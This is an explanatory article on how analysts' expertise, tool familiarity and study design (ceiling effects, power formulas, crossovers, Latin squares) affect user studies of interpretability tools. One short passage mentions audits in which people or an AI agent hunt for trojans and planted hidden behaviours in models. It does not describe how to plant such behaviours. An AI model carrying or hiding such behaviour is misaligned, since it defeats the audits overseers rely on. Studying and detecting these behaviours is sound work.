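# How analysts' expertise, training and practice affect user studies of interpretability tools

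## What a user study of an interpretability tool measures

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained AI model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Developers design how a neural network learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up following, which are encoded in millions or billions of numerical weights that nobody can read directly. An interpretability tool presents some part of the model in a form a person can inspect, such as a picture or a grid of words. In a user study, researchers give people the tool, set them a task about a model and score how well they do. The analyst is the person, or in some recent work the AI agent, who uses the tool. The target model is the model under investigation.

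One analyst may have published on interpretability for years, another may never have trained a model, and a third may know the target model's behavior from daily use. These differences affect how well analysts do the task. They can also affect how much the tool appears to help, which is easy to confuse with their performance.

### Four tools

Feature visualization is a tool for image models. A convolutional neural network (CNN), a common type of image classifier, contains many units called feature maps, which respond to patterns ranging from stripes and textures to parts of objects. Software adjusts an artificial image step by step until one unit's activation (the number it outputs) is as high as possible. The analyst then looks at the image and guesses which pattern the unit responds to. Without extra constraints these images look like noise, so developers add constraints that make them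 look more natural, and it is therefore uncertain how faithfully the final image represents the network.

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, address a different difficulty: a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the target model's activations as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model, the SAE approximates it as

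x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of one "feature". Training penalises reconstruction error and also penalises large values of f, so that on any given word nearly all the features are at zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies the method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

The features come without names, so a person or a language model labels each one after reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that these labels can mislead. A feature for words starting with S may stay at zero on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features. An analyst who knows this will be slower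 to infer from an inactive feature that the concept is absent.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, then converts its final internal state into a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The logit lens applies the same conversion to the states of earlier layers, giving the analyst a grid of words that shows roughly what the model would have predicted at each depth. A word in the grid may have no influence on the final answer, since later layers can overwrite it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) traces the technique to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist.

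Activation patching tests whether an internal activation influences a model's output. The analyst runs the model on two similar prompts, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) teaches the technique with a prompt about which city the Colosseum is in. The model answers "Rome", but it answers "Paris" when an activation from the matching Eiffel Tower prompt is copied in. The copied activation was enough to change the answer for that pair of prompts, but the model may also hold the same information elsewhere, and another pair may depend on a different location.

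### What analysts have to do

In forward simulation, people use an explanation to predict what a model, or a part of it, will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) applied it to single feature maps in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that activated a feature map very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

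Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had students predict the output of whole models, one classifying film reviews and the other income records. Some explanations reveal the model's output, so the researchers tested students on different items from the ones explained. They also balanced the test items between those the model got right and those it got wrong, because otherwise a student could do well by giving the true answer and ignoring the model. In a variant called counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict what the model will do when the input changes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this variant to test the reasons that language models give for their own answers.

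In a survey reported in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), participants labelled two features of an image model's SAE by naming what each responds to, then predicted how strongly each would respond to new images. Most participants correctly labelled the features "branches" and "water". Their predictions were less accurate. The correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and it varied widely among participants. The same people would have done much better in a study that scored only the labels.

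Debugging tasks ask the analyst to find the cause of an error and correct it. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) built a web tool for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The tool ranks SAE features by their contribution to a prediction and lets the user turn each one up or down (activation steering). Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers used it on two faults. In the first, the prediction followed text laid over a picture instead of the object in it. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted the prediction towards a lower-status job. All eight participants corrected both faults, but one fixed the text fault on the fourth attempt without recognising what it was, so a successful repair is weak evidence that the analyst understood the model.

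The search for a hidden behaviour is closest to an audit. The experimenters plant a fault, so they know the right answer, and the analyst has to find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), people looked at visualizations of image classifiers containing trojans, planted triggers that cause a chosen mistake. They identified the right trigger no more than half the time with any single tool. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent the equivalent task with language models.

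Different backgrounds probably help with each of these tasks. Matching photographs to reference images requires little beyond skill at comparing images. An open search also requires the analyst to decide where to look and which suspicious results to test again.

### Tool value

A score of 80% with a tool is hard to interpret unless we know what similar people would have scored without it. Tool value is performance with the tool minus performance without it, or minus performance with a comparison tool. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) writes this difference as "Explanation Effect = Post Accuracy − Pre Accuracy".

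Hase and Bansal measured people's accuracy before and after they saw explanations. One of the methods tested was LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum. With LIME, accuracy on the income records rose by 11.25 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 9 points either way. Accuracy on film reviews rose by 1 point, with a margin of nearly 10, so the explanations could have moderately helped or moderately hurt.

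The measured benefit of a tool depends on what it is compared with. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study reached 82% accuracy with synthetic feature visualizations and stayed close to 50% with no reference images, a benefit of about 30 percentage points. But when the reference images were ordinary photographs that strongly activated the same feature map, participants reached 92%, 10 points higher than with the visualizations.

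Researchers can collect the two scores from different people or from the same ones. In a between-subjects design, each analyst uses only one of the tools; Lincroft and colleagues chose this design "to avoid knowledge transfer across conditions". In a within-subjects design, every analyst uses every tool, as in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues. This lets researchers compare each analyst's own scores across tools, but what analysts learn under one condition carries over to the next.

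### Three kinds of experience

Expertise is the skill an analyst brings to the study in machine learning, interpretability or the model's subject area. Tool familiarity is training and practice with the tool being tested. Model experience is what the analyst has already learned about the target model.

A hypothetical researcher who has studied image networks for ten years opens an SAE browser for the first time, to examine a model that a colleague finished training that morning. The researcher has a lot of expertise but almost no training or practice. They know that a feature label is somebody's guess, but they may need fifteen minutes to find out how to sort the feature table, and they don't know which images the model usually gets wrong. Seven of the eight professionals in Labarta and colleagues' study were similarly new to the tool, having never used activation steering.

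A practice session can change one of these quantities and barely affect the others. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two-hour sessions with SAEfarer, a tool for examining text classifiers. Participants began with a tutorial, then practised on an example model and dataset and answered questions that showed whether they could read the displays. They gained tool familiarity before they saw the model used in the main task. Model experience is harder to exclude. Hase and Bansal's students studied 16 examples of the model's predictions before the first test, so they already knew a little about the model when their "before" score was measured.

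Researchers often use the word "expert" without separating familiarity with a tool from broader expertise. Borowski and colleagues, for example, counted people as experts if they knew feature visualization or at least CNNs. The 12 computer science students who tested *ConceptViz* (2025), a system for exploring SAE features, all knew something about SAEs, but only three had experience of explainability research, so whether they count as experts depends on which kind of experience is meant. The distinction matters in practice because people can gain some familiarity with a tool from an afternoon's training, whereas a background in machine learning takes years.

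### Higher scores and larger gains

Suppose a study tests novices and experts, with and without a tool, and obtains these invented scores out of 100.

| Analysts | Without the tool | With the tool | Tool value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Experts | 70 | 75 | 5 |

The experts score higher in both columns, but the tool adds 20 points to the novices' score and only 5 to the experts'. If expertise brought only a general gain in skill, it would raise the scores with and without the tool by the same amount. The experts would then go from 70 to 90 with the tool, the same 20-point gain as the novices. An interaction is a difference in tool value between groups, which here is 20 − 5 = 15 points.

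The choice of participants can therefore determine a study's main result. A study with only novices would report a gain of 20, and a study with only experts a gain of 5. An even mixture would give 12.5, which describes neither group. If everybody had the tool, the study would yield only the scores with it, 60 for novices and 75 for experts. Those scores would show that experts do better than novices when both use the tool, but not which group it helps more. A tool can also help experts more than novices, if its output is of little use to someone without the background to read it.

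### Ceilings

The same table could come from a tool that improves everyone's performance by 20 points, if a quarter of the questions are so ambiguous that nobody can get them right. The highest attainable score is then 75. Novices move from 40 to 60 as before, but experts, who would have moved from 70 to 90, stop at 75. This is a ceiling effect. The experts' tool value looks small only because the test can't register the rest of their improvement.

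A milder version of this problem arises even when a score of 100 is possible, because it is harder to gain a point near the top of a scale. One way to allow for this is to compare odds. The novices' odds of a correct answer rise from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 2.25. The same factor would raise the experts' score from 70 to 84, a gain of 14 points. So 6 of the 15 points of interaction depend on the choice of scale, and the other 9 still need an explanation.

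Ceiling effects occur in real studies. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested a web application that explains interpretability results in plain language. Eighteen computer science undergraduates answered nine multiple-choice questions, three on each of the application's three pages. Those with the most experience of language models answered every question correctly, the intermediate group scored 98% and the novices 95%. Eidt and Feldhus interpret the narrow gap as evidence that the application lowered barriers for beginners. It may have, but the novices missed less than half a question on average, and easy questions would produce the same figures. Labarta and colleagues describe their 100% repair rate as a ceiling effect.

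A test that is too hard can also hide differences. In one task from *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), 86 people made four predictions about an AI that played games like noughts and crosses. Ten people got the first prediction right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. With nearly everyone failing or nearly everyone succeeding on each prediction, the researchers could find no statistically significant difference between the groups.

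Pilot tests with the strongest analysts can reveal a ceiling effect before the main study begins. A second measure also helps if it can still vary when scores on the first are near the maximum. All of Labarta and colleagues' participants repaired the text fault, but some needed one attempt and others up to four. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, accuracy with photographs was 92%, and people also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

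## How many analysts each design needs

Suppose researchers test a tool that has no effect on scores. They recruit 12 novices, who each score 40 on the task, and 12 experts, who each score 70, then randomly divide the 24 people into two equal groups, one with the tool and one without. The experts split evenly only about a third of the time. If one group gets seven experts and the other gets five, the group averages are 57.5 and 52.5, and the tool appears to raise or lower scores by 5 points. About one time in five, the split is more uneven and the false difference is at least 10 points.

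The researchers could prevent this accident by placing six experts in each group. But they can only balance what they have measured, and people classed as experts by a questionnaire still differ a good deal in ability. A within-subjects design reduces this problem by comparing each analyst's scores with and without the tool. A strong analyst scores well both times, so most of the effect of ability disappears from the difference between the two scores.

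### Two variance formulas

Let σ be the standard deviation of scores among analysts who use the same tool, and N the total number of analysts. In a between-subjects study each tool gets N/2 analysts, so each average has a variance of σ²/(N/2), or 2σ²/N. The two averages come from different people and are independent, so their variances add when we subtract one from the other:

variance of the difference, between subjects = 4σ²/N

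In a within-subjects study each analyst supplies two scores, with correlation r across analysts. The difference between one person's scores has variance σ² + σ² − 2rσ², which is 2σ²(1−r). Averaging over N people gives

variance of the difference, within subjects = 2σ²(1−r)/N

If σ = 20 points, N = 24 and r = 0.5, the variance is 66.7 for the between-subjects study and 16.7 for the within-subjects study. The standard errors, which are the square roots of these variances, are about 8.2 and 4.1 points. They show how far the estimated tool value typically falls from the true one. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (80% power), the true tool value has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The between-subjects study could therefore reliably detect a tool value of about 23 points, and the within-subjects study one of about 11.

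Dividing one formula by the other shows that a within-subjects study needs (1−r)/2 times as many people as a between-subjects study for the same precision. Lakens (2016), in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, explains that the 2 is there because every participant provides two scores, and the 1−r because the difference between those scores varies less when they are correlated. Even when r is zero, half as many people are enough, although each does twice the work.

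The table keeps σ at 20 and asks how many analysts a study needs for 80% power to detect a difference of 10 points.

| Design | Standard error with 24 analysts | Analysts needed to detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Between subjects | 8.2 | 128 |
| Within subjects, r = 0 | 5.8 | 64 |
| Within subjects, r = 0.25 | 5.0 | 48 |
| Within subjects, r = 0.5 | 4.1 | 32 |
| Within subjects, r = 0.7 | 3.2 | about 19 |

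### How consistent analysts are

The saving depends on r, which researchers have to guess before they recruit anyone. Software engineering experiments offer some evidence, since they also give people an intellectual task and a method they have only just learned. In *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues (2022) calculated r for 35 crossover experiments from 15 papers, with 930 participants. The averages were between 0.2 and 0.3, and r was not clearly higher in larger experiments. The team had expected high values, because software managers assume that some engineers are consistently much better than others, and psychologists who give people the same test twice often find correlations of about 0.7. They used a convenience sample, in which 12 of the 15 papers were their own.

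Even at r = 0.25, a within-subjects design needs only 48 analysts, compared with 128 for a between-subjects design. Planning for r = 0.7 is risky because a team would recruit only about 19 analysts, and if r turned out to be 0.25, the study would have less than a 50% chance of detecting the 10-point difference.

A low r can mean that the analysts have similar ability or that their scores are noisy, but only noise increases the within-subjects standard error. Each score can be treated as the analyst's stable ability plus noise, which is everything that varies from one attempt to the next. Then r is the share of σ² that comes from stable ability. In the worked case, σ² is 400 and r is 0.5, so ability and noise contribute 200 each. If the researchers recruit from a single university course, the analysts may be so alike that ability contributes only 50. The correlation then drops to 0.2, but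 the within-subjects standard error stays at 4.1 because ability cancels out of the differences. If the noise instead quadruples to 800, perhaps because people are still learning which buttons to press, r also drops to 0.2, but the standard error doubles to 8.2.

Kitchenham and colleagues could not tell which cause lowered r in their data. They suggest that the student volunteers may have been too similar, the tasks too simple, or the training too short. A new method that helped less skilled participants and hindered skilled ones would also lower r, but in the five studies that reported skill differences, the new method helped the more skilled participants. Inadequate training worries them most because it would also undermine between-subjects experiments, where researchers cannot calculate r because each person gives only one score. They advise researchers to let participants practise over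 several sessions and run the formal test only once r is stable. They also want studies to report r, discuss any value below 0.3, and aim for at least 30 people in each order of a two-order crossover.

A small pilot study cannot reliably estimate r in advance. In simulations where the true correlation was 0.25, Kitchenham and colleagues found that samples of five people gave a negative estimate 32% of the time. With 30 people, 9% of estimates were still negative, and estimates began to stabilise only at around 60 people.

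Researchers can raise r by giving each analyst several tasks per tool and averaging the scores. With four tasks instead of one, the noise in the worked case falls from 200 to 50, r rises to 0.8 and the standard error falls to about 2.0 points, provided the tool helps everyone equally. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, recommends this approach and reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.95 in psychology experiments on reaction times, where researchers routinely average over many trials. Averaging over tasks suits those that take seconds, such as choosing which of two photographs activates a feature map more strongly, but is much harder to arrange when one search for a hidden behaviour takes an afternoon.

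The correlation also affects the reported size of a tool's benefit. Researchers often divide a difference by a standard deviation so that readers can compare studies with different scoring systems. Kitchenham and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this in a crossover. Dividing a 10-point tool value by σ gives 10/20 = 0.5, which is comparable with a between-subjects result. Dividing it by σ√(1−r), the variation within one person, gives 0.71 when r is 0.5 and 1.58 when r is 0.9. The tool adds 10 points in all three cases, so anyone pooling studies needs to know which divisor each one used.

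Confusing the two kinds of effect size can also make a sample-size calculation badly wrong. Brysbaert describes a user who enters an effect of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.95 into the program G*Power, which recommends 8 participants. The program treats 0.4 as a multiple of the spread in people's scores. If the user meant a multiple of the spread in the differences between each person's two scores, the study needs 52.

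### The case for within-subjects designs

Economists mostly use between-subjects experiments. In *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, List (2025) argues that they should consider within-subjects designs more often, partly because a between-subjects design can need four to eight times as many subjects for the same power. By the formula above, those ratios correspond to r = 0.5 and r = 0.75. At the r of 0.25 typical of the software experiments, the ratio would be about 2.7.

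His other reason is that a within-subjects study shows how the effect varies from person to person. In one of his own field experiments, men and women asked the same six dealers at a sports card market for a price. In the first offer from each dealer, the price was $1.67 higher for women on average. When both offers from each dealer were included, the gap was $10. The women's first offers happened to come from the cheaper dealers, which hid most of the difference. Comparing each dealer's two offers also shows that three dealers asked women for more, one asked them for less and two made no distinction.

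Researchers studying an interpretability tool could list individual gains in the same way, but they would have to interpret them cautiously. In the worked case, noise alone gives each analyst's difference a standard deviation of 20 points, so one analyst who gains 25 points and another who loses 5 may have benefited equally. Each analyst would have to do several tasks with each tool to show whether their benefits differed.

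List attaches three conditions to these advantages, beyond the usual requirements of an experiment:

- Everyone has to complete every condition, which he calls a balanced panel. If analysts who find a tool confusing leave before the second session, those who remain will make it look better than it is.
- Outcomes must not drift over time for reasons unrelated to the treatment (temporal stability). Learning and fatigue both break this condition.
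- The effect of one treatment must not depend on what came before or what people expect next (causal transience). Carryover from one tool to another is a violation.

He considers the third condition the hardest to meet, and illustrates it with an experiment by the economist Uri Gneezy about a car salesman who lies to a buyer. Of the people who read only about a lie that cost the buyer $250, 36% called it very unfair. Only 18% of those who also read about a $1,000 lie said the same of the $250 one.

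Whether the conditions hold depends largely on what participants notice. List favours within-subjects designs when they can be "stealth", as in the card market, where the dealers didn't know that anyone was comparing their offers. He is more cautious about "overt" designs, in which people see the treatment change, and "epochal" ones, which leave a long gap between treatments. Studies of interpretability tools are almost always overt, because analysts can see that they have switched from, say, a grid of words to a feature browser. A gap of several months might weaken carryover, but the analysts could learn a lot about machine learning in the meantime. His case for within-subjects designs is therefore weaker for tool studies than the power figures suggest, and he says that researchers should never trade validity for power.

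If analysts do not know what is coming next, the first half of a within-subjects study is also a valid between-subjects study. Researchers who suspect carryover can use only the scores from that half, though the standard error in the worked example then returns to 8.2.

### Detecting a difference between novices and experts

Finding out whether a tool helps novices more than experts takes many more people than finding out whether it helps on average. Gelman (2023) derives this in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* for a between-subjects study with two equal groups. Half of each group uses the tool, so there are four sets of N/4 people, and each set's average has variance 4σ²/N. The interaction is the tool's effect in one group minus its effect in the other. This involves all four averages, so its variance is 16σ²/N, compared with 4σ²/N for the overall effect. The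 interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of N, an interaction of the same size as the overall effect needs four times the sample.

In a within-subjects design, the interaction's standard error is also double that of the overall effect. The interaction's variance is 8σ²(1−r)/N, so with 24 analysts, σ = 20 and r = 0.5, its standard error is 8.2 points, compared with 4.1 for the overall effect.

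Consider again a tool that adds 20 points to novices' scores and 5 to experts'. The average effect is 12.5 and the interaction is 15. If σ is 20 within each group and the analysis allows for the groups' different starting levels, these are the approximate numbers of analysts needed for 80% power:

| Design | To detect the average effect of 12.5 | To detect the interaction of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Between subjects | 80 | 223 |
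| Within subjects, r = 0.5 | 20 | 56 |

This example is favourable because the interaction is larger than the average effect. Gelman thinks it is more reasonable to expect an interaction about half the size of the average effect, as when a tool adds 25 points for one group and 15 for the other. Detecting that interaction takes 16 times the sample needed to detect the average effect. A study with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for the interaction, and the few studies that reach significance will overestimate it by a factor of more than three on average.

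When a tool helps only one of two equally sized groups, the average benefit is half what it would be if the tool helped both groups equally. The difference in benefit between the groups, called the interaction, is twice that average, but detecting either one takes the same sample. The behavioural science blog Data Colada calculates that if a study of 100 people was large enough to find an effect, a follow-up needs at least 400 to show that the effect vanishes in another group. If experts gained 70% less than novices instead of nothing, the same calculation gives about 800.

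Small studies that find "no significant difference between novices and experts" are therefore weak evidence that a tool suits both. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns of the same problem in medicine, where trials rarely have the power to detect interactions and a non-significant test can give "a false sense of consistency". Reporting an estimate with its margin of error is more useful, because readers can see that an interaction of 5 points, plus or minus 16, leaves the question open.

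Experts are also hard to recruit, and adding novices does little to make up for having few experts. With 4 experts and 20 novices, the within-subjects standard error of the interaction rises from 8.2 to 11.0 points. Even an unlimited number of novices would lower it only to 10 points, because the estimate of the experts' gain would still depend on four people. Giving those four experts more tasks would help more than adding novices.

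### Analysts and target models as samples

All these formulas treat the analysts as a sample from a larger population, but a study of one target model has a sample of one in the other direction. A tool may work well on one image classifier and badly on the next. Let τ be the standard deviation of the tool's true value across target models, and suppose each analyst uses both tools on one of M models. If equal numbers of analysts work on each model, the variance of the estimated average tool value across models is

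τ²/M + 2σ²(1−r)/N

With τ = 10, 24 analysts and a single target model, the variance is 100 + 16.7, which gives a standard error of 10.8 points. Recruiting 1,000 analysts would reduce the standard error only to 10.0, while dividing the original 24 among four target models would reduce it to 6.5. The usual standard error of 4.1 leaves out the first term, so it measures uncertainty only about the tool's value on the one model the analysts examined. That may be enough for an auditor of that model, but it does not support a general claim about the tool.

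The same reasoning applies to tasks. A hundred people who answer questions about the same two features provide good evidence about those two features. Brysbaert points out that word-recognition researchers show each participant about 40 words of each type, partly to reduce noise and partly so that their conclusions apply to words they did not test.

A mixed-effects model is a regression that handles both kinds of sampling together. A simple version for a tool study is

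score = b₀ + b₁T + a + m + (u + v)T + e

where T is 1 with the tool and 0 without it. The fixed effect b₁ is the average tool value. The random effects a and m stand for the analyst's ability and the ease of the target model. The terms u and v allow the tool to help some analysts, and work on some target models, more than others. The last term, e, is noise. The regression treats each random effect as a draw from a population and estimates how widely that population varies, so the margin of error on b₁ can reflect both the choice of analysts and the choice of target models. To study expertise, researchers add E, which is 1 for experts and 0 for novices, along with the terms b₂E and b₃ET. The coefficient b₃ is then the interaction.

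This works only if the data contain the relevant variation. With one target model, the regression cannot separate v from the average tool value, and with two or three it can estimate the spread of v only very roughly. If each analyst does only one task per tool, the regression cannot separate u from noise.

Researchers can use simulation to find the sample size for a design with all these terms, since no short formula gives it. List describes the procedure for a simpler regression. The researcher chooses a tool value, a number of analysts and plausible amounts of variation, generates artificial scores and runs the planned analysis on them. The power is the share of many such runs that give a significant result. Before recruiting anyone, a team can use this to compare, say, 24 analysts on one target model with 12 analysts on each of two models.

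## Practice, order and carryover when one analyst tries several tools

Analysts in a within-subjects study know the task better by the time they open the second tool. They may also be tired, and they may have picked up a way of working from the first tool. Researchers usually guard against these effects with a two-period crossover, in which half the analysts use tool A and then tool B, and the other half use B and then A.

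### What a crossover estimates

Let a stand for an analyst's ability, and let A and B stand for what each tool contributes to the score. In the second session everyone's score changes by s, whatever the tool, because of practice or fatigue. The carryover that tool A leaves on the next session is c(A), and the carryover that B leaves is c(B). Apart from noise, the scores are:

| Order | First session | Second session |
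|---|---|---|
| A then B | a + A | a + s + B + c(A) |
| B then A | a + B | a + s + A + c(B) |

Subtracting each analyst's score with B from their score with A gives A − B − s − c(A) in the top row and A − B + s + c(B) in the bottom row. Ability has gone from both. Averaging the two rows removes s as well:

estimate = (A − B) − (c(A) − c(B))/2

The crossover therefore estimates the true difference between the tools minus half the difference between their carryovers.

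Suppose A is activation patching, B is the logit lens, and the task is to find where a language model stores a fact. An analyst who has spent an hour patching has seen that many activations make no difference to the output, so they will be slower to trust a word just because it appears in the logit lens grid. An analyst who starts with the logit lens learns less that helps with patching. Suppose also that first-time users score 60 with patching and 50 with the logit lens, and that practice adds 6 points to everyone's second session. The carryover is 12 points after patching and 2 after the logit lens.

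| Order | First session | Second session | Patching minus logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching first | 60 | 50 + 6 + 12 = 68 | −8 |
| Logit lens first | 50 | 60 + 6 + 2 = 68 | 18 |

The average of −8 and 18 is 5, half of patching's true advantage of 10, because patching also raised the other tool's scores.

When the two sessions are analysed separately, patching leads by 10 points in the first and has no lead in the second. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, show that the usual crossover estimate is a weighted average of these two differences. Random assignment guarantees that the first difference is unbiased, but the second is unbiased only under extra assumptions about carryover.

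The estimate can be too high or too low. If the carryover were 12 points from the logit lens and 2 from patching, the estimate would be 15 instead of 5. If the two tools were equally good but had the original carryovers, the logit lens would appear to be 5 points better.

### What counterbalancing removes

Counterbalancing removes s completely if the two groups are the same size. It also removes carryover if the amount is the same for both tools. If each tool had produced 7 points of carryover, the estimate would have been 10. Ho and Min object that researchers cannot check before running the study whether carryover will be equal, and they advise against using counterbalanced designs to estimate average effects unless practical constraints leave little choice.

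Counterbalancing also cannot help when practice improves analysts' performance more with one tool than with the other. A feature browser with dozens of controls might be worse than a simple grid of words in the first session and better in the second. Averaging the two sessions in a crossover study could then show no difference between the tools, even though they differed in both sessions.

Even so, the crossover can still be the better choice when carryover is unequal. In the earlier example with 24 analysts, the crossover's standard error of 4.1 points and its 5-point bias together give a typical error of about 6.5 points, which is smaller than the first session's standard error of 8.2 points. Adding analysts would reduce the random error but not the bias, so with more than 48 analysts the first session alone gives the more accurate answer.

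*Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2024) makes the same comparison for statistical power. The crossover has more power than the first session alone if carryover shrinks the estimate by less than 41% when the correlation is 0.3, 50% when it is 0.5, and 61% when it is 0.7. In the patching example, the reduction is 50% and the correlation is 0.5, so the two options have equal power. Shi and Ye expect carryover to be small compared with the effect of treatment in clinical trials. That assumption is less safe for a tool that teaches people how to investigate a model.

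### Orders for three or more tools

Four tools can appear in 24 different orders. *Argus* (2020), which describes software for planning experiments, points out that using all of them equally requires a multiple of 24 participants. A Latin square needs only a multiple of four, since it uses four orders and puts each tool once in each position. The simplest version moves the first tool to the end each time:

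- Cyclic: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC
- Balanced: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB

Both sets cancel a practice effect that is the same for every tool. In the cyclic set, however, B comes directly after A in three of the four orders and first in the fourth. In the balanced set, every tool directly follows every other tool once. Penn State's online statistics notes call this set balanced with respect to first-order carryover, meaning carryover from the previous session.

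If using A raises the score in the next session by 12 points and the other tools have no carryover, B's average in the cyclic set rises by 9 points while C and D gain nothing. Researchers could easily conclude that B is the best tool when its only advantage was following A. In the balanced set, B, C and D each gain 3 points, so comparisons among them are fair. A still looks 3 points worse than it should compared with the others, because it can't benefit from its own carryover.

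An analyst who learns a new way of checking evidence will probably keep using it for the rest of the study. If the 12-point gain from using A lasts through every later session, the balanced set of orders adds 6 points each to B, C and D, while the cyclic set adds 9 to B, 6 to C and 3 to D. Balanced orders therefore still keep B, C and D comparable with one another, but A's disadvantage doubles to 6 points.

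With three tools, researchers need all six possible orders to get this balance. *Ptolemy* (2026), a study of three interfaces for exploring data, used each of the six orders twice among its 12 participants. The researchers also rotated three datasets so that no interface was consistently paired with one dataset. A method that the statistician Williams published in 1949 gives this balance for any number of tools, using as many orders as there are tools if the number is even and twice as many if it is odd.

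Giving each participant the tools in a random order is easier, but in a small study a tool may land in the same position too often by chance. *ReVISit 2* (2025), which presents software for running online experiments, therefore recommends Latin squares for studies with many conditions and few participants.

### Practice, sensitization and carryover

An earlier session might affect a later one for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. *Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976), a short guide for psychologists, separates three causes.

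Practice is improvement at the task itself. Greenwald's example is an experiment on how noise affects people's ability to follow a moving target by hand. Counterbalancing may be enough, but the choice of design depends on what the researcher wants to know:

- To study the effect on beginners, each person should work under only one condition, since everyone is a beginner only once.
- To study a well-practised skill, people should train until they stop improving and then work under every condition in counterbalanced order.
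- To study how the effect changes with practice, each person should stay with one condition and take several tests.

A company choosing an interpretability tool for new staff needs the first comparison, while auditors who will use a tool every week need the second.

Sensitization happens when people notice how the conditions differ and change their behaviour in response. Greenwald imagines workers whose room becomes brighter and darker during the day. They may guess that the experimenter is interested in lighting and respond to that guess. In a similar car-salesman experiment that List describes, reading about a larger lie made a smaller one seem less unfair. Greenwald suggests camouflage, such as changing the light too slowly for anyone to notice. Researchers can't hide a change of tool this way, and analysts can often even guess which tool the researchers built.

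Greenwald uses "carryover" to mean an effect of one treatment that persists while researchers test another, as when traces of one drug remain during the test of the next. Greenwald counts practice as a kind of carryover but treats it separately because learning has a special place in psychology.

*QueryVis* (2020) considers all three causes in a study of diagrams that explain database queries. Participants answered many short questions, some with the original code and some with a diagram. The researchers used repetition and a Latin square to control for practice. They accepted sensitization as unavoidable, because anyone who sees a new diagram will compare it with the familiar code. They predicted little carryover from one question to the next, and added that counterbalancing would help in any case. The prediction is reasonable for short questions about separate queries, but counterbalancing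 would prevent carryover from biasing the result only if the carryovers were equal.

### Is transfer usually unequal?

The psychologist E. C. Poulton warned in 1973 that exposure to other conditions can change how people respond to the one under test, and concluded that researchers should normally avoid within-subjects designs or support them with between-subjects results. A 1982 paper extended the criticism to cognitive psychology, where a strategy that people adopt in one condition can influence what they do in the next.

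Ferraro, Kellas and Simpson (1993), in *Failure to maintain equivalence of groups in cognitive research*, tested for unequal transfer between conditions by running the same kind of experiment in within-subjects and between-subjects designs. Participants decided whether strings of letters were words while a second task measured their attention. Two experiments confirmed that transfer was unequal in the within-subjects version, which left its conclusions about attention in doubt.

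A pilot for *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (2017) compared two tools that display complex datasets as flat maps of points. One was a plain map, and the other, ProxiViz, showed more information. People who started with ProxiViz recognised the same datasets when they later saw the plain map, but people who started with the plain map did not recognise them in ProxiViz. The researchers therefore gave all 24 participants in the main study the plain map first, and flipped and rotated the maps between tools.

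Using a single order solved that problem, but it makes the difference between the tools A − B + s + c(B), so ProxiViz gets the full benefit of practice or the full harm of fatigue. The researchers acknowledged a possible slight bias. Using a different dataset for each tool would have prevented recognition in either order, but the researchers would have had to match the datasets for difficulty.

Greenwald accepted Poulton's warning but didn't treat between-subjects results as the standard of truth. People bring their own experience to an experiment, and a single condition also creates a context. Greenwald described an experiment in which people wait for a signal and press a button as fast as they can. If the wait is always half a second, they learn to be ready by then. People who experience several different waits form different expectations. The two designs give different results, and neither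 measures reaction time without expectations.

Greenwald argues that the better design is often the one that resembles the situation researchers want to learn about. People see several newspaper columns or advertisements together, so a within-subjects study of persuasion may be more realistic. Few patients receive two kinds of psychotherapy for the same phobia, so a between-subjects design suits a comparison of therapies. Interpretability researchers often have several tools open at once, so a study that gives each person only one may underestimate how useful that tool is alongside the others. A crossover doesn't reproduce that situation either, because participants no longer have the first tool in the second session.

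### Why a rest period does not help

In drug trials, researchers often leave a gap between treatments, called a washout period, so that the first drug can leave the body. Greenwald notes that separating treatments in time works only if their effects are temporary. A break may make an analyst less tired, but it won't make them forget that a word in the logit lens grid can be irrelevant to the model's answer.

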